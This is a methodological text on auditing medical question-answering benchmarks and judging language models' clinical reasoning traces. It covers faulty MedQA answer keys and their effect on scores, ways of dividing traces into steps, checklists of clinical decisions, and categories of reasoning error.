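Liu, Liu and Wright used a method that needs less medical judgement. They ran OpenAI's o1 on the MedQA test set, and it missed 63 of the 1,273 questions. They found the original of each missed question in one of three commercial question banks (Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio) and compared it with MedQA's copy. Fourteen of the 63 lacked a figure essential to the answer, and another 12 had ambiguities that the question banks had since corrected. These 26 questions account for 41% of the model's apparent errors. The researchers used the other 37 to build categories of reasoning error.

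Some corrections involve more than one added sentence. A MedQA question describes a 78-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease who keeps losing her keys and the television remote, and whose urine contains bacteria. Doctors usually don't treat such bacteria unless they cause symptoms, so the answer depends on whether her forgetfulness is new. In the old version, the forgetfulness could be read as an acute change, which would favour an antibiotic. The corrected version supports giving no treatment. It says that she *continues* to show symptoms consistent with her known dementia, and it reports two urine cultures instead of one.

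This method compares the text with a fuller original, so it catches omissions that a panel of doctors could overlook, such as the unmentioned chest scan. But its range is narrow. The researchers could trace MedQA to its source questions because companies still maintain them. They did not attempt this for MedMCQA, whose compilers drew on assorted websites and books, or for PubMedQA, whose questions come from paper abstracts. And if a company has never noticed a mistake in its question bank, the current version will still contain it, and the comparison won't reveal it.

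The effect on the score is easy to work out. The model answered 1,210 questions in line with the key, so its original accuracy is

$\dfrac{1210}{1273} = 95.1\%$.

Dropping the 26 faulty questions, all of which it had missed, gives

$\dfrac{1210}{1273 - 26} = \dfrac{1210}{1247} = 97.0\%$.

A gain of almost two points is large near the top of the scale. It cuts the error rate from 4.9% to 3.0% and exceeds the 1.3 points that separated the thirteen best models on Vals AI's leaderboard.

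### The questions nobody audited

The 97.0% is biased upward because the researchers traced only the questions that o1 got wrong. An audit of this kind can raise a model's score by removing errors, but it can't lower the score because it never re-examines the answers marked correct.

Some of the 1,210 answers marked right must also belong to faulty questions. If the physicians' strict count of about 94 unfit questions is roughly correct, and o1 missed 26 of them, then it was marked right on about 68. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined faults differently. Dropping those 68 as well would leave 1,142 right answers out of 1,179, or 96.9%, and the bias in the overall score would be tiny.

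The effect would be larger if the organiser corrected the wrong keys instead of dropping the questions. Suppose that 20 of the model's answers were marked right only because they matched a wrong key. Correcting the keys would turn those 20 into errors, lowering the score from 97.0% to 1,190 out of 1,247, or 95.4%, and removing most of the apparent gain. This is plausible because a model trained on MedQA might well reproduce its wrong keys.

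Comparisons between models are affected more. Suppose a second model also missed 63 questions, but only 12 of the 26 that the audit of o1 removed. Both models start at 95.1%. Without the 26 questions, o1 has 37 errors and scores 97.0%, while the second model has 51 errors and scores 95.9%. This gap of more than a point appears only because the audit started from o1's mistakes.

The remedy is to check some of the answers marked right too, using the same procedure and without telling the checkers how each answer was marked. At the rate estimated above, 200 randomly chosen "right" answers would turn up about 11 faulty questions, enough for a rough estimate of the problem's size. The organiser can then weight the two groups to represent the whole test, as described for enriched samples. To compare several models, the organiser should draw the audited questions from the whole test or from the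 misses of every model.

### Setting questions aside when clinicians disagree with the key

Recchia and colleagues used a simpler rule for the 319 difficult MedQA questions in *FindTheFlaws*. They treated a question as reliable if at least one of their two reviewers reached the answer in the key. They reasoned that a clinician had written the key, so a match meant that at least two of three clinical opinions agreed. They kept 222 questions and set aside the other 97.

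The rule does not identify what is wrong with a question. If both reviewers independently chose the same alternative, two of three clinicians would agree against the key, but the question would be grouped with those where the reviewers chose two different answers that differ from the key. Separating the two cases would be more informative, since a shared alternative is a much better clue to the problem.

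Even if the key were perfect, both reviewers would probably disagree with it on many of the same questions. The regular reviewer disagreed with the key on 48% of the questions and the second reviewers on about 46%. If these disagreements were independent, they would overlap on about 22% of the questions, or 71 of the 319. They actually overlapped on 97, so they have some common cause, such as hard questions, errors in the key or the reviewers' mostly British training. Both reviewers also read the model's answer, which could have misled them in the same direction. The physicians who relabelled MedQA for Med-Gemini saw only the questions and options.

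The share of questions set aside also depended on the instructions. At question 150, the researchers told the clinicians that the model did poorly on these questions. The rule set aside 37% of questions before that point and 25% after it. There is no obvious reason for the keys to have improved there, so the drop probably reflects a change in how the clinicians judged them. The rule is therefore a reasonable way to get a safer set of questions for an experiment, but it gives a poor estimate of how many keys are wrong.

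In another part of the collection, the defect is a missing answer option. The main reviewer of 55 surgical questions, each with two possible answers, always preferred the official one, but noted that in two cases an unlisted option would have been better. Recchia and colleagues kept these two questions and marked them as inferior, so that other researchers could decide whether to use them. A clinician who checks only whether the key is the best of the listed options would never report this problem, but it matters for judging the traces, because a model that argues for the unlisted treatment is reasoning well.

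### Auditing answers that come from guidelines

Answer keys can also come from a written guideline instead of an exam board. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, built a test of 2,005 decisions about cancer treatment. They drew 1,586 from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of US cancer centres, using a largely automatic process in which a language model read the documents. The other 419 came from published case reports of colorectal cancer. They tested nine recent models and found 845 questions that none of them answered correctly. Either the models share a weakness or the automatic process produced bad answers for the key.

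To check the answer key, the researchers gave 80 of the 845 questions to two oncologists who had not worked on the project's earlier review. Neither oncologist saw the other's responses or any model's output. For each question, they judged whether the key's answer was clinically correct and, separately, whether it could be found at the relevant point in the guideline. Separating these judgments is useful because an answer can follow the guideline and still be wrong for the patient, or be sensible but absent from the guideline.

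Both oncologists located 76 of the 80 answers in the guideline. Both called the answer wrong in 2 cases (2.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 8.7%), and at least one did so in 3. Even if a tenth of the keys for the 845 questions that no model solved were wrong, about 760 unsolved questions would remain. Wrong answer keys therefore probably don't explain most of the failures on guideline questions.

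The blinding kept the models' answers from influencing the oncologists, but they saw the key from the start and were not asked to answer the questions first. Judging by the 18 physicians in the MedQA study, people are much more likely to accept a key they can see than to reach the same answer alone. The oncologists labelled the key to each of the nine hardest questions either "correct" or "arguable". When a key is arguable, another answer may be defensible, but the scoring would still count it as a failure.

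The audit also provides little evidence about the colorectal cases, which make up a third of the 845 questions but only 3 of the 80 in the sample. The researchers report that the answer keys for these cases did markedly worse on both measures. The recorded answer for each case is the treatment the patient's doctors gave. Doctors tend to publish unusual cases, so the key often records an unusual choice, and a model that recommends the standard treatment may be marked wrong even though its advice is sound.

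Test sets built from hospital records have a similar problem when they use a billing code as the reference diagnosis. Hospitals usually assign these codes for payment after the patient has left. The code may be based on a test result that came days after the notes given to the model, or it may name the condition the hospital treated instead of the one that explains the symptoms. A clinician checking such a key should see only the information the model was given and judge whether the coded diagnosis was the best one at that point.

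### Flagging the questions that every model misses

The check that takes the least effort starts without clinicians. Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for questions on which all twelve models in their main comparison disagreed with the answer key, and found 107 among 3,076 from four medical tests. On 94 of these, at least eight models chose the same answer. If the models had merely lacked the knowledge, their answers would have been spread more widely across the options.

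Agreement of this kind is a reason to check the key, but it doesn't prove the key is at fault, because models from different companies are trained on much of the same web text and can pick up the same mistake. When the researchers had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, examine the keys, it judged 65 of the 107 (61%) to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous, compared with 60 of the 445 (13%) for questions on which the four leading models disagreed. Suspect keys therefore seem to be more common among the questions every model got wrong, as far as one can trust a model to judge them.

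The check misses many faulty questions. Only 12 of the 107 flagged questions come from MedQA, where the physicians' strict rule implies about 94 unfit questions. Even if all 12 are faulty, the check missed about 80 others because at least one model gave the recorded answer. With twelve models and four options, at least one model will often match the key by luck, by elimination or from memory. Questions with corrupted text or missing figures are especially likely to be missed, because a model can still guess the recorded answer. An organiser with little money can have clinicians first review the keys to questions that every model got wrong, and should add a random sample of the rest to find out what kinds of faults the check misses.

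### What to do with a faulty question

If only the answer key is wrong, the organiser can correct it and rescore the models' existing answers. But if the question itself has to be reworded, the organiser must run every model on it again, because the existing answers were to the old wording.

| Fault | Remedy | Existing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Missing figure or data | Restore it from the source. Otherwise drop the question from the accuracy score and use it to test abstention | Run the models again if restored |
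| Key error | Correct the key once clinicians agree on the replacement and cite support for it | Rescore |
| Ambiguous question | Accept every answer that clinicians can defend, or add the detail that settles it | Rescore, or run again if the wording changes |
| Outdated guideline | Update the key and record the guideline's edition and date | Rescore |
| Corrupted text | Repair it from the source, or drop it | Run again if repaired |

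Dropping a question is the safest choice when clinicians can't agree on the answer, but also the easiest to abuse, because someone who knows the scores can find reasons to drop questions their favourite model missed. The organiser should therefore set the voting rule before looking at the scores, exclude the same questions for every model, and publish the results with and without the excluded questions.

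Accepting several answers works for the question about the infant with the murmur. In MedQA's version, a model could reasonably choose either the 22q11 deletion or the mother's drinking, so both should count as correct. But this raises the chance of guessing correctly on that question from 25% to 50%, and a test with many such questions becomes easier to pass by luck. Adding the sentence about tetany instead leaves the question with one best answer, but requires running the models again.

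A dropped question can still be useful to clinicians reviewing the reasoning, because they can judge each step against medical knowledge without the key. In the infant's case, the reasoning for fetal alcohol syndrome may be sound, and the reasoning for the 22q11 deletion may include a false claim about calcium. Reviewers only need to know that the key has been withdrawn, so that they don't treat an answer that differs from it as evidence of a mistake.

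Abstention, or declining to answer, deserves credit when a question can't be answered as it stands. A doctor asked to interpret a missing graph, for example, should say that it is missing. Models have been poor at this. On the 26 faulty questions in the audit of o1, neither o1 nor the smaller o3-mini identified any missing figures or ambiguities. GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, identified five missing figures and one ambiguity. Normal exam scoring would give no credit for those six observations, even though it would give full marks for a lucky guess.

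Zhang and colleagues' cancer test shows how to give that credit. In 348 of its questions, the right response is to ask for a missing fact, such as the result of a genetic tumour test that determines whether a drug can work. The scoring program compares what the model asks for with what is missing, so a vague request for "more information" isn't enough. The best model got 24.1% of these questions right. The program also separately labels cases where a model stops despite having all the information it needs. Without a penalty for this, a model could get full marks for abstention by refusing to answer anything.

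## Dividing the reasoning into steps and clinical decision points

Once reviewers have checked the question and its answer key, they can segment the trace into steps to judge one at a time. They then map those steps to the decisions a clinician has to make in the case, such as which diagnosis to favour or whether to treat. A short program can do the segmentation, but mapping needs a clinician to identify the decisions. Reviewers who stop after segmentation can find false statements, but they can't show that the model left out something important.

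### Cutting the text into steps

In the distillation audit by Jiang and colleagues, a program starts a new step at each line that begins with a number and a punctuation mark, such as "3." or "3)", or with "Step 3". It drops headings and items shorter than 20 characters, cuts each step off at 800 characters and keeps at most 12 steps per trace. If a trace has no numbered list, each paragraph of at least 30 characters becomes a step.

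The details of a rule for dividing traces into steps can matter a lot. In a sample of 500 questions, only 22% of the original model's traces and 11% of the trained model's had numbered steps, so most "steps" in the audit were paragraphs. The limit of 12 steps cuts off the end of a long trace, where errors are most common. The judge model found errors in 8.9% of the steps in the first fifth of the original model's traces and 46.0% in the last fifth.

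Jiang and colleagues also cut the traces into chunks of whole sentences and into windows with a fixed number of words, to see whether the splitting rule affected their result. The same judge model labelled the pieces each time.

| Rule | Questions | Error rate, original model | Error rate, trained model | Average gap per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered items, otherwise paragraphs | All 1,273 | 30.6% | 50.3% | 16.1 points |
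| Sentence chunks | First 500 | 60.1% | 77.5% | 13.4 points |
| Fixed word windows | First 500 | 59.1% | 77.3% | 15.2 points |

The original model's error rate roughly doubled although its reasoning stayed the same. The choice of questions doesn't explain this, since the numbered rule gave 31.0% on the first 500. The likely reason is that the pieces got longer. The original model's traces averaged 8.8 steps under the numbered rule but only about 5.2 sentence chunks, and the judge marks a piece as an error if any claim in it is false. If a share $q$ of all claims are false, and the errors are independent, a piece with $k$ claims contains at least one error with probability

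$1 - (1 - q)^k$.

With 10% of claims false, that gives 10% for pieces with one claim, 27% for three claims and 47% for six.

A step-error rate therefore means little without the rule used to divide the reasoning into steps, and 30% from one review isn't comparable with 60% from another that divided the text differently. Comparisons between models are more reliable, provided that the organiser divides all the traces the same way. Here the trained model did worse by 13 to 16 points under every rule.

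Each rule has a drawback. Numbered items follow the model's layout, so a change of writing style can change the score. Sentences often depend on their neighbours, and a reviewer who sees only "This makes it unlikely" can't judge it. Fixed windows cut sentences in half and produce far more steps for a wordy model. On the 37 hard MedQA questions left after Liu and colleagues' source audit, traces averaged 1,319 characters for o3-mini and 11,055 for DeepSeek-R1.

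A sensible unit for human reviewers is one claim that a clinician could call true or false, shown with the earlier text beside it. A program can first divide the reasoning into steps, and a person can then split any step that contains several claims. The organiser also needs a rule for claims that the model later withdraws. In the distillation audit, the judge saw one step at a time. This kept a plausible story from influencing its judgments, but it also hid any later correction of a mistake. A reviewer with the whole trace can label the mistaken step "wrong, later corrected".

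### Why omissions escape

The step-error rate is the number of steps labelled as errors divided by the total number labelled as errors or as correct, so a test the model never mentions counts towards neither number. Suppose a patient has sudden breathlessness and a swollen calf, and the model writes eight true sentences about pneumonia without mentioning a possible blood clot in the lung. All eight steps are labelled correct, and the error rate is 0%. Omissions can even lower the error rate, because a model that avoids a difficult decision can't write a false sentence about it. Jiang and colleagues state that their audit does not score completeness.

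Such an omission can look natural. *Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?* (Merenda, Gómez-Pérez and Rigau, 2026) gives an example that compares a physician's reasoning with that of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The patient is a 22-year-old man whose lips and tongue swelled after a football hit him in the face, and who has had similar attacks before. The physician concludes that he has hereditary angioedema, in which the body lacks a protein that controls swelling, and chooses fresh frozen plasma, which supplies it. The model recognises angioedema but chooses epinephrine, the treatment for a severe allergic reaction. It also mentions that plasma may help in the hereditary form. But in the extracts that the paper prints, it never decides which form this man has, so a reviewer has no sentence on that decision to mark.

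To find omissions consistently, clinicians have to list the decisions a case requires before they read the model's reasoning trace. An attentive reviewer may notice an omission without a list, but a fluent trace draws attention to what it covers, and two reviewers will notice different omissions.

Sorting steps or questions by type can show what kind of thinking a model does badly, but it can't reveal a missing test, because types such as "deduction" don't correspond to decisions a doctor has to make about a patient. Jiang and colleagues used keywords to sort steps into roles, so that "rule out" marked the elimination of an option and "wait" marked a correction. Merenda and colleagues sorted 150 questions by whether they call for forming a hypothesis, working out its consequences, generalising from observations, or a combination of these.

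### A fixed sequence of stages

The simplest method uses the same list of steps for every case. *Clinical Evaluation of the Clinical Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Yano, Kakizaki and colleagues, 2026) divided the care of a kidney patient into nine steps and released the information in three stages.

| The model receives | It must then |
|---|---|
| The main complaint and first findings | 1. Summarise the problem; 2. give three possible diagnoses; 3. suggest further questions or examinations; 4. recommend tests |
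| Test results | 5. Interpret them; 6. update the diagnosis; 7. propose treatment |
| The treatment given and its outcome | 8. Plan the monitoring; 9. say what to do if the patient gets worse |

Four nephrologists chose nine published cases and scored four models' answers without knowing which model had written them. They gave 0 for an incorrect answer, 1 for a reasonable but suboptimal one and 2 for a correct one. The paper appears to add the four nephrologists' marks together, for a maximum of 8. Scoring each step separately showed that the models did best at summarising the problem and updating the diagnosis, with an average of 7.50 on each, and worst at the initial list of diagnoses (6.56) and the treatment plan (6.58). In one case, the models did not adapt their treatment plans adequately when a patient with nephrotic syndrome, in which the kidneys leak protein, suddenly developed nocardiosis,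 a bacterial infection.

The scores are not very reliable. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was only 0.36 even for the average of all four reviewers. This may be partly because most marks were near the top of the scale, which leaves few real differences to agree on. The paper also reports an average of 8.00 with a standard deviation of 0.87, which is impossible if 8 is the maximum.

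The design also cannot show which steps a model would omit, because each step had its own prompt. The study shows how well a model answers when asked for three possible diagnoses, but not whether it would have considered alternatives by itself. A reviewer can still use the nine steps as a checklist for an ordinary trace, although some will not apply, and a heading like "recommend tests" is too broad to identify which test this patient needs.

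### Reference steps written by experts

A more specific list sets out the reasoning that each question requires. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, made such lists for MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 difficult questions from ten public datasets, including MedQA. Two physicians independently wrote out the steps for each question, and a third settled their disagreements. The score for a trace is its coverage,

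$R = \dfrac{\text{required steps found in the trace}}{\text{required steps}}$.

The marker checks the whole trace for each required step, so the model can present its reasoning in any order and at any length. How the trace is divided no longer affects the score, but a missing step lowers it.

When medical experts scored twelve models, coverage ranged from 45.3% for Med42-70B to 75.9% for MedGemma-27B, a fairly small medical model from Google. The ranking by final-answer accuracy was quite different, with OpenAI's o3 first at 69.2% and MedGemma at only 38.4%. Zhou and colleagues attribute such gaps partly to wrong answers that contain valid reasoning and right answers that rest on flawed reasoning. Another possible reason is that OpenAI does not release o3's full reasoning, so the experts could score only the reasoning included in its responses.

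MedGemma's result also points to a weakness of coverage as a measure. A model can mention most of the required steps and still get most of the answers wrong, because false statements that are not on the list do not lower its score. Coverage also weights every required step equally, so a model that misses one step out of five scores 80% even if that step determines the treatment. Evaluators should therefore report coverage alongside the step-error rate and mark which steps on the list are critical.

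The study also offers some evidence for writing the list in advance. Zhou and colleagues had a judge model score the traces using the physicians' steps, and its scores ranged from 48% to 77% and closely tracked the experts' scores. When the judge instead decided how many steps each question needed while reading the trace, it gave every model between 82% and 91%, and its scores had little relation to the experts'. Clinicians may also set a lower standard just after reading a persuasive answer, even though they know more medicine than that judge did. In the study's human evaluation, the experts counted the necessary steps during the assessment, so their scores may be somewhat generous.

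### Obligations that follow from a suspected disease

Writing a list for every question takes a lot of expert time. Writing one for each disease takes less, because it can be reused whenever a model suggests that disease. *VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026) does this for respiratory medicine. If a model suggests a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung, it must look at the imaging, assess the risk and consider other causes of breathlessness. If it suggests interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that scar or inflame the lung, it must check for autoimmune disease, infection and harmful exposures.

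VeriDx stores these obligations in disease profiles. Each profile lists the disease's typical presentation, the findings for and against it, the diseases that resemble it, the information to collect, the essential tests and the criteria for settling on the diagnosis. Language models extracted the profiles from 2,563 guidelines and reference documents, and physicians reviewed them. The program labels each obligation as satisfied, unresolved or violated. A missing test or an alternative that the model never ruled out can count as a violation, so omissions become visible. Information not yet in the patient's record counts as unresolved, because a missing result is not a negative result.

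Cao and Chen tested VeriDx on 188 complex lung cases by letting it correct a model's reasoning. With the full system, GPT-5.5 scored 0.68 for revising its diagnosis as new evidence arrived and 0.64 for planning investigations. Without the disease profiles, it scored 0.36 and 0.33. Profiles written by specialists raised the scores only slightly, to 0.71 and 0.66. These results are good evidence that the profiles contain useful medical knowledge, but only indirect evidence that the individual labels are right, because a correction can help even when some of the labels behind it are wrong.

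The approach also depends on which diseases the model suspects. A disease that appears neither in the trace nor among the lookalikes in a profile creates no obligation, so the program can miss the most serious omission, which is failing to consider a disease at all. Language models also extract the claims and judge the obligations, and Cao and Chen warn that an early misreading can carry through to later labels. Nobody has yet tested the system outside respiratory medicine. A clinician reviewing by hand can use the idea more safely by first listing the dangerous diseases that could explain the patient's symptoms, then adding the obligations for the diseases the model names.

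### General scales of reasoning quality

Medical teachers also have scales that don't need a list for each case or disease. One is Revised-IDEA, which scores the notes doctors write when they admit a patient to hospital. According to *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), it gives up to 4 points for the case summary and up to 2 each for the list of possible diagnoses, the explanation of how the findings support them, and the discussion of alternatives. A total of 6 or more out of 10 counts as high quality.

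Such a scale is quick to learn, and reviewers can apply it consistently. The review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* cites an intraclass correlation of 0.84. In *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation*, clinicians used two of the scale's four parts to rate more than a thousand admission notes by trainee doctors at two institutions.

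Language models score suspiciously high on this scale. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), OpenAI's o1-preview got full marks on 78 of 80 responses to teaching cases, compared with 28 of 80 for senior physicians and 16 of 80 for residents. When nearly every response gets 10 out of 10, the scale can't distinguish a good model from a better one. The same study counted how many "cannot-miss" diagnoses each response included at the patient's first assessment, and o1-preview was not significantly better than the physicians on that measure. Much of its lead on the scale seems to come from writing up cases in full, which busy doctors often don't do.

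The rubric review similarly criticizes Revised-IDEA for measuring, in practice, how well someone writes down their reasoning in a note. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* adds that the scale does not directly measure how well a diagnosis fits the patient's findings. Revised-IDEA is best as a quick measure of presentation, and a reviewer who wants to know whether a model considered a particular test still needs a checklist.

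### A worked case

The corrected question about the 78-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease and bacteria in her urine shows how the parts fit together. She has come for an annual check-up with no complaints and normal vital signs. Both urine cultures grew more than 100,000 colony-forming units of *Enterobacter*, a gut bacterium, and her urine contains white blood cells and nitrites. The options are three antibiotics (trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, nitrofurantoin and levofloxacin) and no treatment.

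Before reading any trace, a clinician could write down four decision points:

1. **Change from baseline.** Is her forgetfulness new or worse? Her daughter describes a continuation of the dementia, so it is not.
2. **Infection or colonisation.** Bacteria can live in the urinary tract without causing illness, which is common in older women. White cells and nitrites can occur either way. Without urinary symptoms or a fever, this looks like colonisation.
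3. **Treat or not.** Colonisation needs no antibiotic here. The usual exceptions, pregnancy and certain urological procedures, don't apply.
4. **Which drug.** This decision arises only if she needs treatment.

The following trace is invented for illustration. It ends with the first option, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole.

1. Both cultures grew more than 100,000 colony-forming units of *Enterobacter*, and the urine contains white cells and nitrites.
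2. Older patients with a urinary infection don't always report pain or a frequent need to urinate.
3. A urinary infection can cause confusion in older people, and this patient keeps losing her keys.
4. She should start an antibiotic.
5. Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is often active against *Enterobacter*.

A reviewer who marks one step at a time would probably pass steps 1, 2, 3 and 5 and reject step 4, for a step-error rate of 20%. If the model had written the same words as one paragraph and the program had treated it as one step, the rate would be 100%. The map shows where the reasoning went wrong, which neither rate does.

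| Decision point | Relevant steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change from baseline | 3 mentions the lost keys | Omitted: no step compares her present state with her usual one |
| Infection or colonisation | 1, 2 and 3 | Omitted: the model assumes infection and never considers colonisation |
| Treat or not | 4 | Made, but wrong |
| Which drug | 5 | Should not arise |

The trace covers only one of the three decisions that the case requires, and gets that one wrong. It also recommends trimethoprim without mentioning that the woman takes lisinopril for her heart and blood pressure. Trimethoprim can raise potassium to dangerous levels in older people who take such drugs. This omission would matter a great deal if a doctor followed the advice, but it doesn't explain the wrong answer.

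The reviewer can find the decision that determines the answer by correcting one decision at a time and following the consequences. Choosing a different drug only replaces one wrong option with another. Correcting "treat" to "don't treat" fixes the answer but leaves the reason for treating in place. If the first decision is corrected to say that the forgetfulness was not new, step 3 no longer supports an infection, and there is no longer a reason to prescribe an antibiotic. The first decision is therefore the earliest one whose correction changes the answer.

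Cao and Chen did something similar with their lung cases. When they replaced GPT-5.5's first list of diagnoses and tests with a specialist's, the accuracy of its final diagnosis rose only from 0.30 to 0.36. When they also replaced the second list, which comes after the first results, accuracy rose to 0.88. The second stage therefore seems decisive, although a specialist's updated list may nearly reveal the diagnosis.

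A reviewer can also change the details of the case instead of the reasoning. In *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning*, You, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models edit individual findings in a case and measured how much the confidence in a diagnosis changed. For this woman, the reviewer could write that the forgetfulness began three days ago and run the model again. If the model recommends the same antibiotic with the same confidence in both versions, the timing probably had little influence on its answer, even if the trace cites it as a reason.

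Clinicians should answer the edited question too, because the right answer depends on the guideline they follow. The people who corrected the question evidently saw a sudden change as a reason to treat. The Infectious Diseases Society of America's 2019 guideline instead recommends looking for other causes and watching the patient closely when an older patient has bacteria in the urine and new confusion but no fever or urinary symptoms. Under that guideline, new forgetfulness alone would not justify an antibiotic, and the answer depends on the second decision, whether the bacteria are causing an infection or only colonising. The reviewers need to choose the guideline before they write the list.

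### When experts take different routes

One objection to any such list is that good doctors reach the same answer in different ways. An experienced physician might write only "Asymptomatic bacteriuria, no treatment" for this case. That is correct and complete enough for a colleague, but a strict marker would fault it for omitting the change from baseline. Another physician might argue that even new confusion would not justify antibiotics without a fever or urinary symptoms, and so never settle whether the forgetfulness is new. If both lose marks, the score measures how closely their reasoning resembles that of the person who wrote the list.

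Models vary at least as much. Liu and colleagues describe a question that requires connecting deficiency of the antibody IgA with coeliac disease, and coeliac disease with poor absorption of vitamins such as vitamin E. OpenAI's o1 considered IgA deficiency and identified one option as vitamin E deficiency, but never connected the two. GPT-4.5 attributed that option to hereditary disorders and eliminated it. DeepSeek-R1 went through the problem three times. The models' reasoning had little in common, but a reviewer can check whether each one made the necessary connection.

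Reviewers can therefore require decisions without prescribing their order or wording. The physician's short answer implies that the forgetfulness is not a symptom of infection, so a reviewer can mark the first decision as "implied" and give credit for it. For the second physician, the list can accept either establishing that the forgetfulness is not new or explaining why it wouldn't matter. Cao and Chen's reference answers similarly separate required items from optional but acceptable ones, so a model isn't penalized for omitting an optional test, and reviewers can still see when it orders far too many.

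MedCTA, the set of tasks for medical AI agents by Ashraf and colleagues, accepts several final answers where more than one is medically correct, but it compares the agent's steps with a single clinician-verified path. The best of 18 models got 31.5% of the final answers right, and none completed any task under the strictest measure of the path. The researchers attribute this mostly to practical failures, such as stopping early or using the wrong tool, and they are probably right. But a measure on which every model scores zero can't help choose between them, and a single reference path can't show whether some agents took a different route that a clinician would have accepted.

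When alternatives are accepted, a reviewer who likes a trace can nearly always think of a reason to excuse what it lacks. The organiser can limit this by having two clinicians independently write the list and its alternatives, then combine their versions before the review begins. If a trace takes a reasonable route that neither of them foresaw, a clinician who doesn't know which model wrote it should decide whether to accept it. If the clinician accepts it, the reviewers have to add that route to the list and re-mark the earlier traces so that every model gets the same credit for it.

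## Labelling, classifying and confirming errors

Once reviewers have divided a trace into steps and listed the decision points, they need to agree on what counts as an error before they start marking errors. If one reviewer marks only false statements and another also marks risky advice, they will report different error rates for the same trace.

### Five kinds of error

Most errors in medical reasoning are of five kinds:

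- A false medical claim contradicts established knowledge. Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025), in *Medical Reasoning in LLMs*, examined the seven MedQA questions out of 100 that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong. In one of them, the model correctly identified the enzyme hexokinase but claimed that its maximum speed is high, when it is low.
- A misread case fact contradicts the patient's record. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, describe traces that treated illnesses from a patient's past as current.
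- An invalid inference goes beyond what the facts support, even if the facts are right. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a step that rules out a disease only because a common but nonessential symptom is absent.
- An omission leaves out something the case requires. When a clot suddenly blocked a patient's leg artery, the model in Moëll and colleagues' study went straight to surgery and skipped heparin, the anti-clotting drug that should come first.
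- An unsafe recommendation could harm the patient if someone followed it. Liu and colleagues, who traced MedQA questions to their sources, describe reasoning that underestimated the risk of fatal bleeding from a clot-dissolving drug in a patient who was coughing up blood.

A mistake can fit more than one category. Skipping heparin, for example, is both an omission and a safety error. Reviewers can record a main category and add others.

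A reviewer needs a medical reference to detect a false medical claim, but can detect a misread case fact by reading the case carefully. Which error is more common depends on the test. Liu and colleagues had a judge model sort a small model's false statements. On MedQA, the small model averaged 2.6 false statements per trace, and about 2.5 of them contradicted medical knowledge. On PubMedQA, where the model has to interpret a study, it averaged 1.1 per trace, and about 0.7 of them contradicted the text it was given.

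Reviewers also need a rule for cautious wording. Jiang and colleagues instructed their judge model to ignore the difference between "X is" and "X may be" and consider only whether the underlying claim is medically wrong. This prevents a model from avoiding error labels by adding "possibly" to every claim. But sometimes the cautious word changes the claim. For example, cystic fibrosis may cause vitamin K deficiency but doesn't always.

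### Errors and differences in practice

A reviewer can easily mistake a difference in practice for an error. One of the seven cases in Moëll and colleagues' study concerns porphyria cutanea tarda, a disease that makes the skin blister in sunlight. Doctors treat it by regularly removing blood, which lowers the body's iron, or with low doses of the drug hydroxychloroquine. The model chose the drug, largely because the patient's ferritin, a measure of stored iron, was normal. The study's clinician counted this as an error because removing blood is the usual first choice and can work even at normal iron levels, but also described hydroxychloroquine as an alternative first-line treatment. The model's choice therefore looks more like a difference in practice, even though it doesn't match the answer key. A reviewer could fairly have marked an error if the model had claimed that removing blood can't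 help at normal iron levels.

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) allowed for such differences in their scoring. They took 100 real cases in which a doctor had asked a specialist for written advice, and listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take in response. A panel of 29 physicians rated how far each action's benefit outweighed its harm, with three ratings per action. The rubric marks some actions as acceptable alternatives to others. The physicians rated the actions rather than a model's answers, so persuasive writing couldn't influence them.

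For a smaller review, a simple rule may be enough. A treatment step is an error if it conflicts with the guideline chosen for the review and the reviewer finds no other current guideline that supports it. If another current guideline does support the step, the reviewer labels it an acceptable alternative and counts it as correct. That support has to apply to the patient in the case. For example, a guideline that recommends penicillin for an infection doesn't justify giving it to a patient who is allergic to it.

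### What to do with uncertain steps

A reviewer may be uncertain because the medical evidence is unsettled, because the step is too vague to judge, or because the question falls outside the reviewer's specialty. A different reviewer can resolve only the last of these, so it helps to record the reason for each "uncertain" label.

The step-error rate excludes uncertain steps. The organiser can also calculate the lowest possible rate by counting them all as correct, and the highest by counting them all as errors. Jiang and colleagues' published counts for two of their judge models show how much this choice can change the rate. Kimi-K2.6, their main judge, labelled the full test set, and the smaller GLM-4-32B labelled 500 questions.

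| Judge and model judged | Uncertain steps | Error rate, uncertain left out | Counted as correct | Counted as errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi, original model | 8.9% | 30.6% | 27.8% | 36.7% |
| Kimi, trained model | 8.8% | 50.3% | 45.9% | 54.7% |
| GLM, original model | 60.8% | 9.7% | 3.8% | 64.6% |
| GLM, trained model | 69.2% | 17.3% | 5.3% | 74.5% |

With Kimi's labels, the original model's error rate is 28% if uncertain steps count as correct and 37% if they count as errors, and the trained model's rate is about 18 points higher in both cases. With GLM's labels, the original model's rate could be anywhere from 4% to 65%, a range too wide to be very informative, and the gap between the models is less than 2 points if uncertain steps count as correct.

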